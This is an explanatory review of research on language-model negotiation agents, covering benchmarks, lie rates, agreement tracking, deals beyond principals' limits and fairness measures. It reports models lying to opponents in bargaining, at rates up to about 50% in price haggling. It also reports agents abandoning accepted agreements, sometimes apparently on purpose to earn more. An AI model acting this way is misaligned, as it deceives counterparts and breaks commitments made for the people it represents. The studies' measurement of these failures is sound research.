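Zhu and colleagues had other language models judge the transcripts for lies and for the reputation each negotiator would earn. The judges didn't know which model they were judging, and the researchers checked their judgments against those of human annotators. Lie rates were 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Rates were often higher in price haggling, where claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50.4% in price haggling and 23.3% in the multi-issue cases.

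In 3,270 multi-issue deals, models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the surplus, and models with better reputations took slightly less. A typical difference in either lying or reputation was associated with a difference of about two percentage points in the share of the surplus. Lying may not be the cause, since a model that bargains hard may both lie more and win more.

GPT-5.2 had the highest reputation score (0.644) despite having one of the highest lie rates. The reputation judges may have valued its courtesy more than its honesty, or missed the lies. A real opponent who later discovered the lies would probably give it a lower score.

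### Scoring what people prefer

Oh and colleagues argue that profit alone misses what people want from a negotiation. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has nine kinds of market, with complications such as deception, a monopoly seller, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad name. They score the buyer with MERIT, which adds three parts:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

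Surplus is the buyer's share of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's maximum price. Negotiation power is the drop from the seller's opening price to the final price, divided by the gap between the opening price and the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio measures how closely the product bought matches the one the buyer wanted, by comparing numerical summaries of their descriptions.

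Suppose the bicycle seller from earlier, whose cost is 80, opens at 120. A buyer who would pay at most 100 gets the right bicycle for 87. The surplus part is 13/20 = 0.65, the power part is 33/40 = 0.825 and the ratio is 1, so MERIT is about 2.49 out of 3.

The weights come from 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations and picked the better one. MERIT predicted their choices better than profit did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 against 0.68. For a given product and opening price, though, MERIT's first two parts both rise in a straight line as the price falls, so they rank deals in the same order as profit, and only the acquisition ratio can change that order. Much of the improvement may come from people caring about getting the item they wanted.

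Oh and colleagues report on old models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and models from Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 families. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average MERIT score (1.381) and reached deals in 80.3% of negotiations. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached deals more often (88.5%) but scored lower. The models were also sensitive to the opening price. When a camera seller opened at $550 instead of $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average instead of $432. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $423 when it made the first offer as the buyer, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it went first than when the seller did.

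### Free talk and bare offers

*LLM Rationalis?* tested whether talking affects bargaining, using the house sale described earlier, with a zone of agreement from $225,000 to $235,000. The researchers had four small OpenAI models bargain with copies of themselves, 100 times each, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. The two sides talked freely in one version and exchanged only prices in the other.

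The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and measured rigidity as

1 − 1.32 / (*a* × number of turns)

where *a* is the steepness of the curve and 1.32/*a* is roughly how many turns the fastest concessions take. If a side makes most of its concessions within two turns out of six, its rigidity is 0.67. A side that concedes evenly throughout has a rigidity near 0.

| Negotiators | Median price, talk | Median price, offers only | Buyer's rigidity, talk / offers | Seller's rigidity, talk / offers |
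|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 0.53 |

People settled at the midpoint with or without conversation, and removing it hardly changed the models' prices either. Two of the models sold at the seller's minimum, which left the seller with no surplus.

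A high rigidity index doesn't mean that a negotiator is stubborn in the ordinary sense. GPT-4o mini's sellers have the highest score in the table, yet they gave away everything in a short burst. The fits are also fragile, since each curve has four adjustable parameters and the negotiations lasted only about five or six turns.

The buyers in the study typically opened at $225,000, exactly the seller's hidden minimum. The researchers take this as a sign that the buyers weren't reasoning about the other side, but the prompt may explain it. In later experiments, which varied how much pressure each side was under, the buyer's instructions named $225,000 as its target price. A buyer with that target would be following its instructions by opening there, and it would also be making a good opening offer.

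In these later experiments, bargaining position mostly had no effect on the models' deals. GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in all six situations when it had details of the house and its neighbourhood. With GPT-4.1 nano, a buyer who was in no hurry and had other houses to choose from still paid the full $235,000. The researchers conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but all four models they tested were small. Later TERMS-Bench results contradict this conclusion, with GPT-5.5 winning more than three times as much surplus as GPT-4o mini.

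### Rivals on the same side of the table

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then pairs them up, based on shippers preferring the lowest rate they have agreed and carriers the highest. It leaves no shipper and carrier apart if both would rather be paired with each other. An agreed deal is worth zero, however good the price, if the matching doesn't pair the two parties.

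They entered nine purpose-built programs on each side and varied which side was short of partners. The table shows five of the carriers. The margin is how far the rate was above the route's reference price, averaged over all negotiations.

| Carrier's method | Matched, balanced market | Margin | Matched, too few shippers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 93% | −$46 | 94% | −$62 |
| Optimises each offer | 80% | $84 | 69% | $64 |
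| Imitates the optimiser | 79% | $99 | 62% | $65 |
| Learned by practice, no rivals | 62% | $90 | 16% | $41 |
| Learned by practice against rivals | 92% | $29 | 92% | $36 |

The rule-based carrier had the highest match rate in the balanced market but the worst margin. The program trained without rivals earned good margins in the balanced market but lost most of its matches when carriers had to compete for shippers. A two-party test would not have shown this drop. Training against rivals prevented it but produced a program that agreed to low prices, partly because the input describing its other negotiations never changed during training.

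De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then tested nine language models that they could run on one computer. These were versions of Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Against the optimiser and its imitator, the models lost 32 of 36 comparisons significantly and won none. Against the rule-based program, they won four and lost ten. Two of the four wins occurred because the models often failed to get a match and scored zero, which beats a negative margin. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, earned the highest average profit of any shipper ($1,264), but its lead was not statistically significant.

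DeepSeek-R1 70B got a match only 2.5% of the time because its replies took about 92 seconds, over the 90-second limit. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute the slow replies to their hardware.

These losses don't show that purpose-built software still beats the best language models, because all nine models tested are older than the leading models of 2026. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of 13 newer models easily beat fixed rules, but fixed rules are a much weaker opponent than an optimiser designed for one market. No published test has matched a leading model of 2026 against such an optimiser.

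### The benchmarks side by side

The companies behind these models have since replaced many of them, so the table lists which ones each study tested.

| Study | Models | What is hidden | Partner | What counts as success | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, NegotiationArena | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and 2.1 | Seller's cost and buyer's value, in the haggling game | Another language model | Ending with more than the partner; average payoff | Whether a win came from skill or from the partner's mistakes |
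| Zhang and colleagues, TERMS-Bench | 13, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Price limit, urgency and stance | A simulator with fixed rules | Surplus, correct exits, accurate beliefs, few violations | How people react to stubbornness; trades across issues |
| Zhu and colleagues, PieArena | 13, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 | Each side's payoffs and alternative | The same model, other models, or students (GPT-5 only) | Size and share of the surplus; judged honesty and reputation | How often unscreened models accept impossible deals |
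| Oh and colleagues, AgoraBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 | Buyer's maximum and seller's cost | Another language model | MERIT, for the buyer only | How well a model sells |
| *LLM Rationalis?* | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, o4-mini | Each side's price limit | A copy of the same model | Price relative to the midpoint; timing of concessions | Skill against a different opponent |
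| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, freight market | Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 | Shipper's sale price and costs; the exact reference price, from shippers | Purpose-built programs, with rivals on the same side | Profit after matching | How leading models of 2026, or people, would do |

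## Why do agents accept impossible or losing deals?

An agent can make three kinds of mistakes when it closes a deal. Suppose it is selling a bicycle for an owner who will take no less than 80. If it agrees on 87 with delivery and then writes a contract without delivery, it has lost track of the agreement. If it promises delivery by Friday when the owner has no van, it has agreed to something the owner can't do. If it accepts 75, it has gone below the owner's limit. Researchers have mostly studied these mistakes separately, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

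### Recording what both sides accept

Agreement tracking means recording, turn by turn, which terms both sides have accepted. *Agreement Tracking for Multi-Issue Negotiation Dialogues* (Mannekote, Dorr and Boyer, 2023) introduced it as a task for software. The record has one entry for each issue, which stays empty until both parties agree on a value. Restaurant-booking software similarly records, for example, that a customer wants Chinese food in the town centre, but it only has to track one person's wishes.

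Mannekote and colleagues used Negochat, a corpus of 105 conversations about a job offer. A person recruited online played the employer and a program played the candidate. The two negotiated salary, working hours, job title, pension, promotion prospects and a company car. The program's sentences were stiff, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3 reword the dialogues.

To find out how far simple rules could go, they wrote a tracker that receives perfect labels for every message. The labels mark each offer, acceptance and rejection, along with the terms on offer. The tracker keeps a list of open offers for each side and a list of confirmed terms, and updates them with three rules:

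- An offer adds its terms to the speaker's open offers.
- An acceptance moves all of the other side's open offers to the confirmed list.
- A rejection deletes the open offers of both sides.

The table applies these rules to the start of one conversation.

| Turn | Message, in short | Employer's open offers | Candidate's open offers | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer | Proposes no company car | No car | | |
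| 2. Candidate | Accepts, then asks for a 20% pension | | 20% pension | No car |
| 3. Employer | Offers the 20% pension for a 10-hour day | 20% pension, 10 hours | 20% pension | No car |
| 4. Candidate | Refuses, then asks for 8 hours and a 10% pension | | 8 hours, 10% pension | No car |
| 5. Employer | Offers a $60,000 salary if the candidate takes the 10% pension | $60,000, 10% pension | 8 hours, 10% pension | No car |

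The confirmed list matches the corpus's annotation at every turn. By turn 5, both sides have proposed a 10% pension, but the employer has tied it to a salary of $60,000. Neither has accepted the other's offer, so the pension is not yet agreed.

The rules fail when a party accepts only part of an offer. If the candidate now accepted the pension but refused the salary, the tracker would confirm both. Later in the conversation, the employer asks whether $60,000 or $90,000 would be acceptable and the candidate picks $90,000, but the rules don't determine which salary to record. The rules also never remove a confirmed term, so renegotiating one would leave two entries for the same issue.

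Mannekote and colleagues measured joint accuracy, the share of turns at which the whole record is exactly right. The rules scored 0.50, even with perfect labels. The best trained model, a 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5, scored 0.56 when it was first trained on booking conversations and 0.47 when it wasn't. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct records, the rules scored 0.85 and the model 0.83, so a typical wrong record probably had only one or two bad entries.

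These results are now mainly of historical interest, because T5 is tiny by current standards and the corpus is small. They do show that understanding each message is much easier than working out what a "yes" refers to. After training on just ten conversations, a T5 model labelled 74% of single messages correctly, while the best tracker trained on ten conversations had a joint accuracy of only 20%.

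### Forgetting one's own proposal

Newer models can write down a correct plan and still not act on it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies this with a game in which two agents buy from a shared pool of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents send up to five messages each, then submit their purchases separately. If together they request more of a resource than the pool holds, called an overdraw, both get nothing for that round.

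Suppose the pool holds six units of stone and the agents agree to take four and two. If the first agent then orders five, the orders total seven and neither agent earns anything, even though both understood the plan.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, against themselves and each other. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios in which every model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with all the information, so the difficulty of the puzzle alone can't explain the failures.

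The agents overdrew the pool in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% when their goals conflicted most and 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible. Talking still helped in the most competitive games, where pairs that could exchange messages earned 63.2% of the best possible joint score, compared with 18.0% for pairs that couldn't.

A language model then labelled the transcripts, marking an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the overdrawn rounds. Yao and colleagues read some of these rounds themselves and found two patterns. In what they call proposer amnesia, an agent suggests a split, gets agreement, and then works out a new purchase from scratch in its private notes without mentioning its own proposal. In self-commitment abandonment, an agent drops its accepted plan when it notices a purchase that would earn it more.

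The labels also show that most broken agreements do no visible damage. The model labeled 492 of the 2,880 rounds as having abandoned agreements, but by these percentages only about 190 of those rounds were overdrawn. Counting only failed deals would miss the other 300 or so.

The labels are approximate because the model agreed only moderately with human annotators on a sample of 40 rounds. An agent that switches to a better-paying purchase may be breaking its word on purpose. Yao and colleagues leave distinguishing deliberate breaches from unintentional ones to later work.

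They tested one fix in 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, letting each agent see the other's projects from the start.

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with a mistaken picture of the other's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
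| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Sharing the information almost eliminated misunderstandings, but the agents broke their agreements nearly as often as before, so ignorance of the other side doesn't seem to be the cause. The agents also became more likely to settle on a mediocre plan early and stick to it.

Agents earned points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdraw, so an overdraw has one useful effect in a repeated game. Two agents that meet once to sell a car have no later round in which to benefit.

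In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the effect of reasoning before answering varied widely between models. The models played a version of Deal or No Deal in which both players earn nothing if their final proposals conflict. GPT-5 scored 87.9 out of 100 in English with its reasoning mode on and 32.3 with it off. Claude 4 barely changed (94.4 with reasoning, 90.1 without), and a version of Llama 3.3 retrained to reason did worse than the original (24.3 against 43.5).

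The score also falls when a model breaks the game's formatting rules, so a low score doesn't always mean that the players' final proposals conflicted. Reasoning may still help a model reconstruct the agreed split before it writes its proposal, but it raised GPT-5's costs by nearly 400% across the study.

### Deals that fail when someone tries to carry them out

Two agents can agree to an impossible deal even when both remember its terms perfectly. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) measures this with a simulation in which six invented countries bargain over tariffs and the share of each product that one country buys from another. The countries negotiate once a year, and the simulation runs for four quarters between talks.

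When two countries reach a verbal deal, software turns it into a list of terms and checks them. The importer and exporter must be the right way round, the trade route must exist, the simulation must support that type of term, and a country's suppliers can't together provide more than 100% of what it buys. The software discards any term that fails. Both sides then have to sign.

A valid contract can still fail on delivery if the exporter has promised more than it can produce. Suppose a country can ship 100 units and has signed contracts for 80 with one partner and 60 with another. Each contract passes the checks, but the country is 40 units short. If both partners have equal priority, the simulation cuts the orders proportionally, to about 57 and 43 units.

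Kong and colleagues score each country's health from 0 to 100 after five simulated years. The score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and how close the country came to its trade targets. All the language-model agents in the table use GPT-4o-mini. Kong and colleagues designed the last one, TACTIC, which checks terms before signing and records how earlier deals turned out and notes on each opponent.

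| Agent | Verbal agreement | Final health score | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Language model with a prompt | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| Language model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to the value of the deals. Their table supports this only in part, since the agreement rate ranks the five agents in the same order as the health score does. However, the agreement rate does not show how large the differences between the agents are. TACTIC agreed only 10 points more often than the prompted model but met far more of its trade targets.

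In one example from Kong and colleagues, an agent that wants to export machinery wins a broad verbal promise of market access. Either the software discards the promise or the promise contains too little to change trade, and the shortfall against the country's export target falls only from 24% to 21%. In a matching example, the agent asks for a specific share and a small tariff cut, and the shortfall drops to 10%. Kong and colleagues don't count how many verbal deals failed the checks and how many failed on delivery, so the study doesn't establish which problem is more common.

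### Deals worse than the agent's own limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models bought cars, electronics and houses from each other. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget from its user. Each agent had instructions to refuse any deal beyond its limit.

Each product came with five buyer budgets. If an item lists at $1,000 and costs the seller $800, the budgets are $1,200, $1,000, $900, $800 and $640. With the $640 budget, any sale puts the buyer over budget or the seller at a loss, and a price between $640 and $800 does both.

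| Model | Buyer over budget | Seller below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The table's rates are averages over the five budgets. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the list price, so overspending rates for tighter budgets are higher than these averages. Most sellers also did worst against buyers with the lowest budget. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of those cases, and o4-mini sold at a loss only to these buyers, and only occasionally.

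The figures depend partly on GPT-4o, which estimated the wholesale costs, extracted the latest price from each round of dialogue and judged whether the buyer had accepted. If it mistook a polite reply for an acceptance, the study would record a violation that never happened. All nine models are also at least a generation old.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models on a harder contract. A supplier makes a product for 30 a unit, and a shop sells it for 60. They agree on a quantity and a total payment. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. Actual demand varies around the average with a standard deviation of 10, and the shop earns nothing on unsold units.

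This makes the shop's limit hard to calculate. Suppose average demand is 40 and the shop orders 40. Demand falls below 40 half the time, so the shop sells about 36 units on average and takes in about 2,160. A buyer that assumes all 40 will sell expects 2,400, so it may agree to pay 2,300 and lose about 140 on average.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with copies of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations altogether. Liang and Xu sorted the models into three levels of strength and called a contract irrational if either side could expect to lose money on it. They compared the results with an equilibrium calculation of the deals that two perfectly rational bargainers would reach.

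| | Reached a deal | Irrational contracts | Rounds needed | Surplus kept | Surplus kept with delay priced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 6.5% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 100.0% | | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

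The irrational contracts came almost entirely from two models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which produced them at rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. In 109 of the 138 cases the buyer overestimated its revenue, and in the other 29 the supplier accepted less than its costs. Even among the strongest models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, as the seller, agreed three times to terms that lost money for one side in 1,440 negotiations between different companies' models.

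The last column shows a loss that no limit would prevent. Liang and Xu gave each side a patience factor, which shrinks the value of a deal with every extra round. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the same deal in the first. The agents usually found good terms but took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark, so they kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark.

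That figure overstates the loss in most real settings, since a round between two programs takes seconds. Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test. The figure would be more realistic if a person had to approve every offer or if other buyers were competing for the same goods.

### Agreeable training, weak arithmetic or missing records?

Weak arithmetic explains GPT-4o-mini's results much better than researchers' common suggestion that training models to be helpful makes them too ready to agree. The model broke its budget least often in the consumer sales. In TERMS-Bench, run by Zhang and colleagues, it never made a losing deal in the no-deal episodes, and it turned down or lost almost half of the good deals. Yet as a shop in the supply-chain study, it signed losing contracts 33.9% of the time. In the first two tests, it had to compare a price with a limit in its prompt, but in the third it had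 to work out the limit itself.

The models that could reason before answering signed very few losing contracts, which also suggests that arithmetic errors cause these deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the three weakest models that could reason, signed them at a rate of 2.9%. But the two models that couldn't were also the oldest, so their age could explain the difference. Letting GPT-5.2 reason more made its bargaining faster but didn't change how often it closed deals or how good the terms were, so extra reasoning seems to matter little once a model is strong enough.

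Arithmetic errors can't explain every broken limit. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, GPT-4.1 sometimes sold below its minimum to o3 but almost never to other buyers. Comparing an offer with a minimum takes the same arithmetic whoever the buyer is, so something in how o3 bargained must have led GPT-4.1 to accept. The same explanation fits the sellers in the consumer sales who conceded to the poorest buyers.

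It is still unclear whether training models to be agreeable causes this weakness, because none of these studies compared a model before and after such training. In the resource game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 44% of explicit proposals about what it should take, while GPT-5 mini followed 21%, so models trained to be helpful can still differ a lot in how readily they go along with others.

The best explanation for the forgotten proposals in the resource game is that the software kept no record linking the agents' proposals to their final orders. The agents had written the correct numbers themselves and could still see the conversation when they chose their purchases.

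### Offers in a fixed format

One remedy is to make agents put their offers in fixed fields, as Bergemann and colleagues did by keeping binding offers separate from messages. If one side accepts the other's exact offer, the two can't end up with different versions of the deal, which would remove the conflicting final proposals in Deal or No Deal.

A fixed format doesn't improve the offers themselves. Liang and Xu repeated their negotiations with numbers only. The share of talks ending in a deal fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the surplus kept before accounting for delay fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The weakest models dropped from 91.0% to 87.7%. If persuasive talk had been the main reason for their bad contracts, removing it should have helped them.

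In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini also entered the price per unit in the field for the total payment. For an order of 40 units at 45 each that cost the supplier 1,200 to make, this would mean entering 45 instead of 1,800. Liang and Xu corrected these errors by hand, but payment software would not have done so.

### A stored record of terms

As a second remedy, the software could save each accepted term and compare the final order with the saved list. In the stone example, it would find that the order was for five units when the agreement was for four, and send it back. Yao and colleagues propose this kind of support for keeping commitments but haven't tested it.

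When the 2023 tracker had to work from conversation, it was exactly right only about half the time. This suggests building the record from formal acceptances, since enforcing a wrong record could be worse than having none. Showing agents all the relevant information barely reduced broken agreements, so adding the record to an agent's prompt may not be enough, which suggests that the software has to make the comparison itself.

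There is better evidence for remembering how past deals turned out. Over 20 consecutive simulations, a version of TACTIC that kept no memory between simulations rose from 58.4 to 65.2 on the health score. The full version, which carried its notes forward, rose from 58.2 to 73.2. This memory helps an agent avoid partners who don't deliver, but it can't recover a term the agent wrote down wrongly. Kong and colleagues designed both the agent and the simulation, and they warn that TACTIC's advantage may not carry over to simpler bargaining.

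### Blocking offers beyond the limit

The most direct way to stop an agent from breaking its limit is a program that calculates what each deal is worth and refuses those that lose money. The program needs only its own side's figures, so it doesn't have to reveal anything to the other party. For a bicycle it compares two numbers, and for the shop it works out expected sales. Liang and Xu recommend such a check on both sides whenever weaker models negotiate, although they didn't run one.

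Before accounting for delay, the agents missed 4.56% of the possible surplus. Losing contracts accounted for only 0.56 percentage points of that, and most of the rest came from deals that were profitable for both sides but had the wrong quantity. These figures suggest that a check would protect the party about to lose money without making the deals much more efficient.

TradeWar contains a rough test of checking a deal's terms without judging its value. Kong and colleagues removed TACTIC's memory, opponent notes, planning and reflection. This version seems to keep the check that rejects invalid terms before signing, yet it scored 51.6, below the plain prompted model's 57.1. They note that the check doesn't decide whether a weak but workable deal is worth signing.

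A blocking program also stops only the deals that violate the limit it enforces. In the consumer sales, some buyers with a budget of 120% of the list price paid more than the list price. This usually happened after the seller asked for the budget early, the buyer revealed it, and the seller quoted a price close to it. A program that enforced only the budget would have approved these sales, but one that also enforced the buyer's reservation value would have blocked them if another shop sold the item at its list price.

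Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with more money bargained less hard and accepted the first price that fitted their budget. The average discount was almost nine percentage points lower for the largest budgets than for the smallest. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because all of these purchases were within it.

Blocking can also prolong talks that should end. In the consumer sales, some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until they reached the cap of 30 rounds. This was most common among weaker models with small budgets. An agent will probably do the same if a program refuses the only price on offer and the agent has no rule for walking away. A limit on price therefore needs a limit on rounds too, which is harder to set because the strongest models in the supply-chain study got their good terms partly by taking longer.

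## How is fairness measured, and who gets the better deal?

A program that enforces a price limit keeps its own side from losing money, but a deal can respect both sides' limits and still give one of them nearly all the gain. Whether such a deal counts as unfair depends on the test used. Researchers have borrowed several tests from economics, and even in a single camping game, the best deal differs from one test to another.

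### Four tests on one camping deal

The simplest test of fairness is equal payoffs, where a smaller gap between the two sides means a fairer deal. The CaSiNo campers scored 19 points (P1) and 22 points (P2), a gap of 3.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two sides' gains over walking away:

Nash product = (P1's points − P1's walk-away points) × (P2's points − P2's walk-away points)

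Each camper gets 5 points for walking away, so their deal has a Nash product of 14 × 17 = 238. The deal with the most total points gives them 15 and 27, for a product of 10 × 22 = 220. A large total raises the product, but a deal that leaves either side with little more than its points for walking away has a low product because one factor is small. None of the 64 ways to divide the nine packages has a higher Nash product than the deal these two players found.

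A division is envy-free if neither side would rather have the other's share. The nine packages are worth 36 points in total to each camper, so a camper envies the other whenever their own share is worth less than 18. P1 values their own packages at 19 and P2's at 17, while P2 values their own at 22 and P1's at 14, so neither wants to swap. Under the deal with the highest total, P1 would value their own packages at 15 and P2's at 21, and so would envy P2.

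| Outcome | P1 | P2 | Total | Gap | Nash product | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal they made | 19 | 22 | 41 | 3 | 238 | Yes |
| Highest total | 15 | 27 | 42 | 12 | 220 | No |
| Smallest gap of any deal | 19 | 18 | 37 | 1 | 182 | Yes |
| Walking away | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The third row shows how the gap alone can mislead. P1 takes two packages of water and all the firewood, and P2 takes the rest. Compared with the real deal, P1 scores the same and P2 loses 4 points, yet the gap shrinks from 3 to 1. If they walk away without a deal, the gap is zero.

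The gap also depends on the units. If the researchers had doubled all of P2's points, including those for walking away, the gap in the real deal would have been 25, while every Nash product would have doubled, leaving their order unchanged. In CaSiNo the units are comparable because a point pays both players the same money, but a dispute over a refund and an apology has no common unit.

The fourth test, fair process, is whether each party had a chance to speak, heard the truth and was free to refuse. P2, for example, had overstated their need for water. A test that uses only the final points gives this deal the same score as one with the same points reached honestly. Few datasets record anything about process, though KODIS, the corpus of disputes over a jersey, includes players' reports of how they felt about it.

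### What ST-GFN's fairness loss rewards

Singh trained ST-GFN to reduce a sum of three errors:

total loss = deal loss + payoff loss + 0.7 × fairness loss

fairness loss = ( |predicted payoff A − predicted payoff B| − |actual payoff A − actual payoff B| )²

If the program predicts 20.5 points for each camper, the predicted gap is 0, the actual gap is 3, and the fairness loss is 9. The loss is zero whenever the predicted gap equals the actual gap, however large that gap is, so a forecast of 36 and 0 has no fairness loss if the negotiation ended 36 and 0.

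A program that predicted every payoff correctly would also get every gap right, so the fairness loss only matters when its predictions are uncertain. If a program can determine that one camper will get 22 and the other 19, but not which, training it only on squared payoff errors leads it to predict 20.5 for both, because any other guess risks a larger error. This averaging makes forecasts look more equal than real negotiations are, and the fairness loss counteracts it.

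In this example, if the payoff loss averages the two players' squared errors, the best forecast moves to about 21.6 for one camper and 19.4 for the other. The predicted gap becomes 2.2, much closer to the true gap. But the program has to choose the winner at random, and its average squared payoff error rises from 2.25 to about 3.5. Swapping the winner and loser doesn't change the fairness loss, so only the payoff loss penalises a wrong choice.

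Singh measures the result with Inequality Discrepancy, which takes the same difference between predicted and actual gaps but averages its size over all *N* test negotiations instead of squaring it:

Inequality Discrepancy = (1/*N*) × Σ | |predicted gap| − |actual gap| |

| Corpus | Model | Inequality Discrepancy | Payoff error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | Logistic regression | 13.44 | 11.43 |
| CaSiNo | ST-GFN, no fairness loss | 3.79 | 2.56 |
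| CaSiNo | ST-GFN | 2.13 | 2.90 |
| DealOrNoDeal | Logistic regression | 1.51 | 2.62 |
| DealOrNoDeal | ST-GFN, no fairness loss | 1.55 | 2.04 |
| DealOrNoDeal | ST-GFN | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The fairness loss cut the discrepancy by 43.8% on CaSiNo and 25.4% on DealOrNoDeal, but raised the payoff error by 13% and 3%, as expected from the example. Without the fairness loss, ST-GFN was no better than logistic regression at forecasting the gap on DealOrNoDeal.

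Singh also credits the fairness loss with slightly better generalisation on DealOrNoDeal. Accuracy rose from 84.32% to 84.39%, less than one extra correct dialogue in a thousand. As with the payoffs, Singh doesn't report the error from always guessing the same value, so it's hard to tell whether an error of 2.13 points is good.

### The case for reflecting inequality

Singh calls this approach reflective, meaning that the program reproduces the inequality in the data "without enforcing an exogenous egalitarian bias". A good argument for this is that if the training had rewarded small gaps, ST-GFN would have learned to describe lopsided negotiations as balanced, and a mediator relying on it would get no warning when it was most needed. The forecasts have to be accurate because Singh wants to use them in software that supports group negotiations and alerts people to imbalances.

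The argument is weaker when a forecast is used as advice. Suppose one group of applicants has usually accepted lower salaries. A program that accurately predicts this pattern is a good diagnostic tool, but if it also tells the next applicant what to expect, it may help preserve the gap. Singh's introduction describes the danger that models pick up and amplify unfair patterns in old data. The fairness loss can stop a program from hiding those patterns, but it doesn't remove them.

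An alert also has to show who is losing out, but the fairness loss ignores the sign of the gap. If the program can't tell which camper will get 22, restoring the sign would bring back the averaging that Singh wanted to avoid, because a squared penalty on the signed gap is smallest when the predicted gap is zero. A better design might separately predict the size of the gap and the chance that each side ends up ahead.

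Singh acknowledges that Inequality Discrepancy covers only outcomes, not procedural justice. The measure is best understood as a test of how accurately a program forecasts inequality, so a lower score doesn't make any negotiation fairer.

### A score that treats no deal as fair

Some benchmarks do score the outcome itself. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, had 13 language models play more than 80,000 games in three families: dividing a sum of money, haggling over a price, and persuading a buyer. (Shapira also led the later study that predicted AI agents' next moves from tables.) When two players divide money and the first gets a share *p*, the score is

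fairness = 1 − 4 × (*p* − ½)²

An even split scores 1, a 60–40 split 0.96, a 75–25 split 0.75 and a 100–0 split 0. The score doesn't account for the value money loses with delay, although that loss is part of the game. If one player's money loses 20% of its value each round and the other's loses nothing, an even split of $100 in the third round is worth $32 to the first player and $50 to the second, but it still scores 1.

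For a price, the score is

fairness = 1 − 4 × ((price − midpoint) / *M*)²

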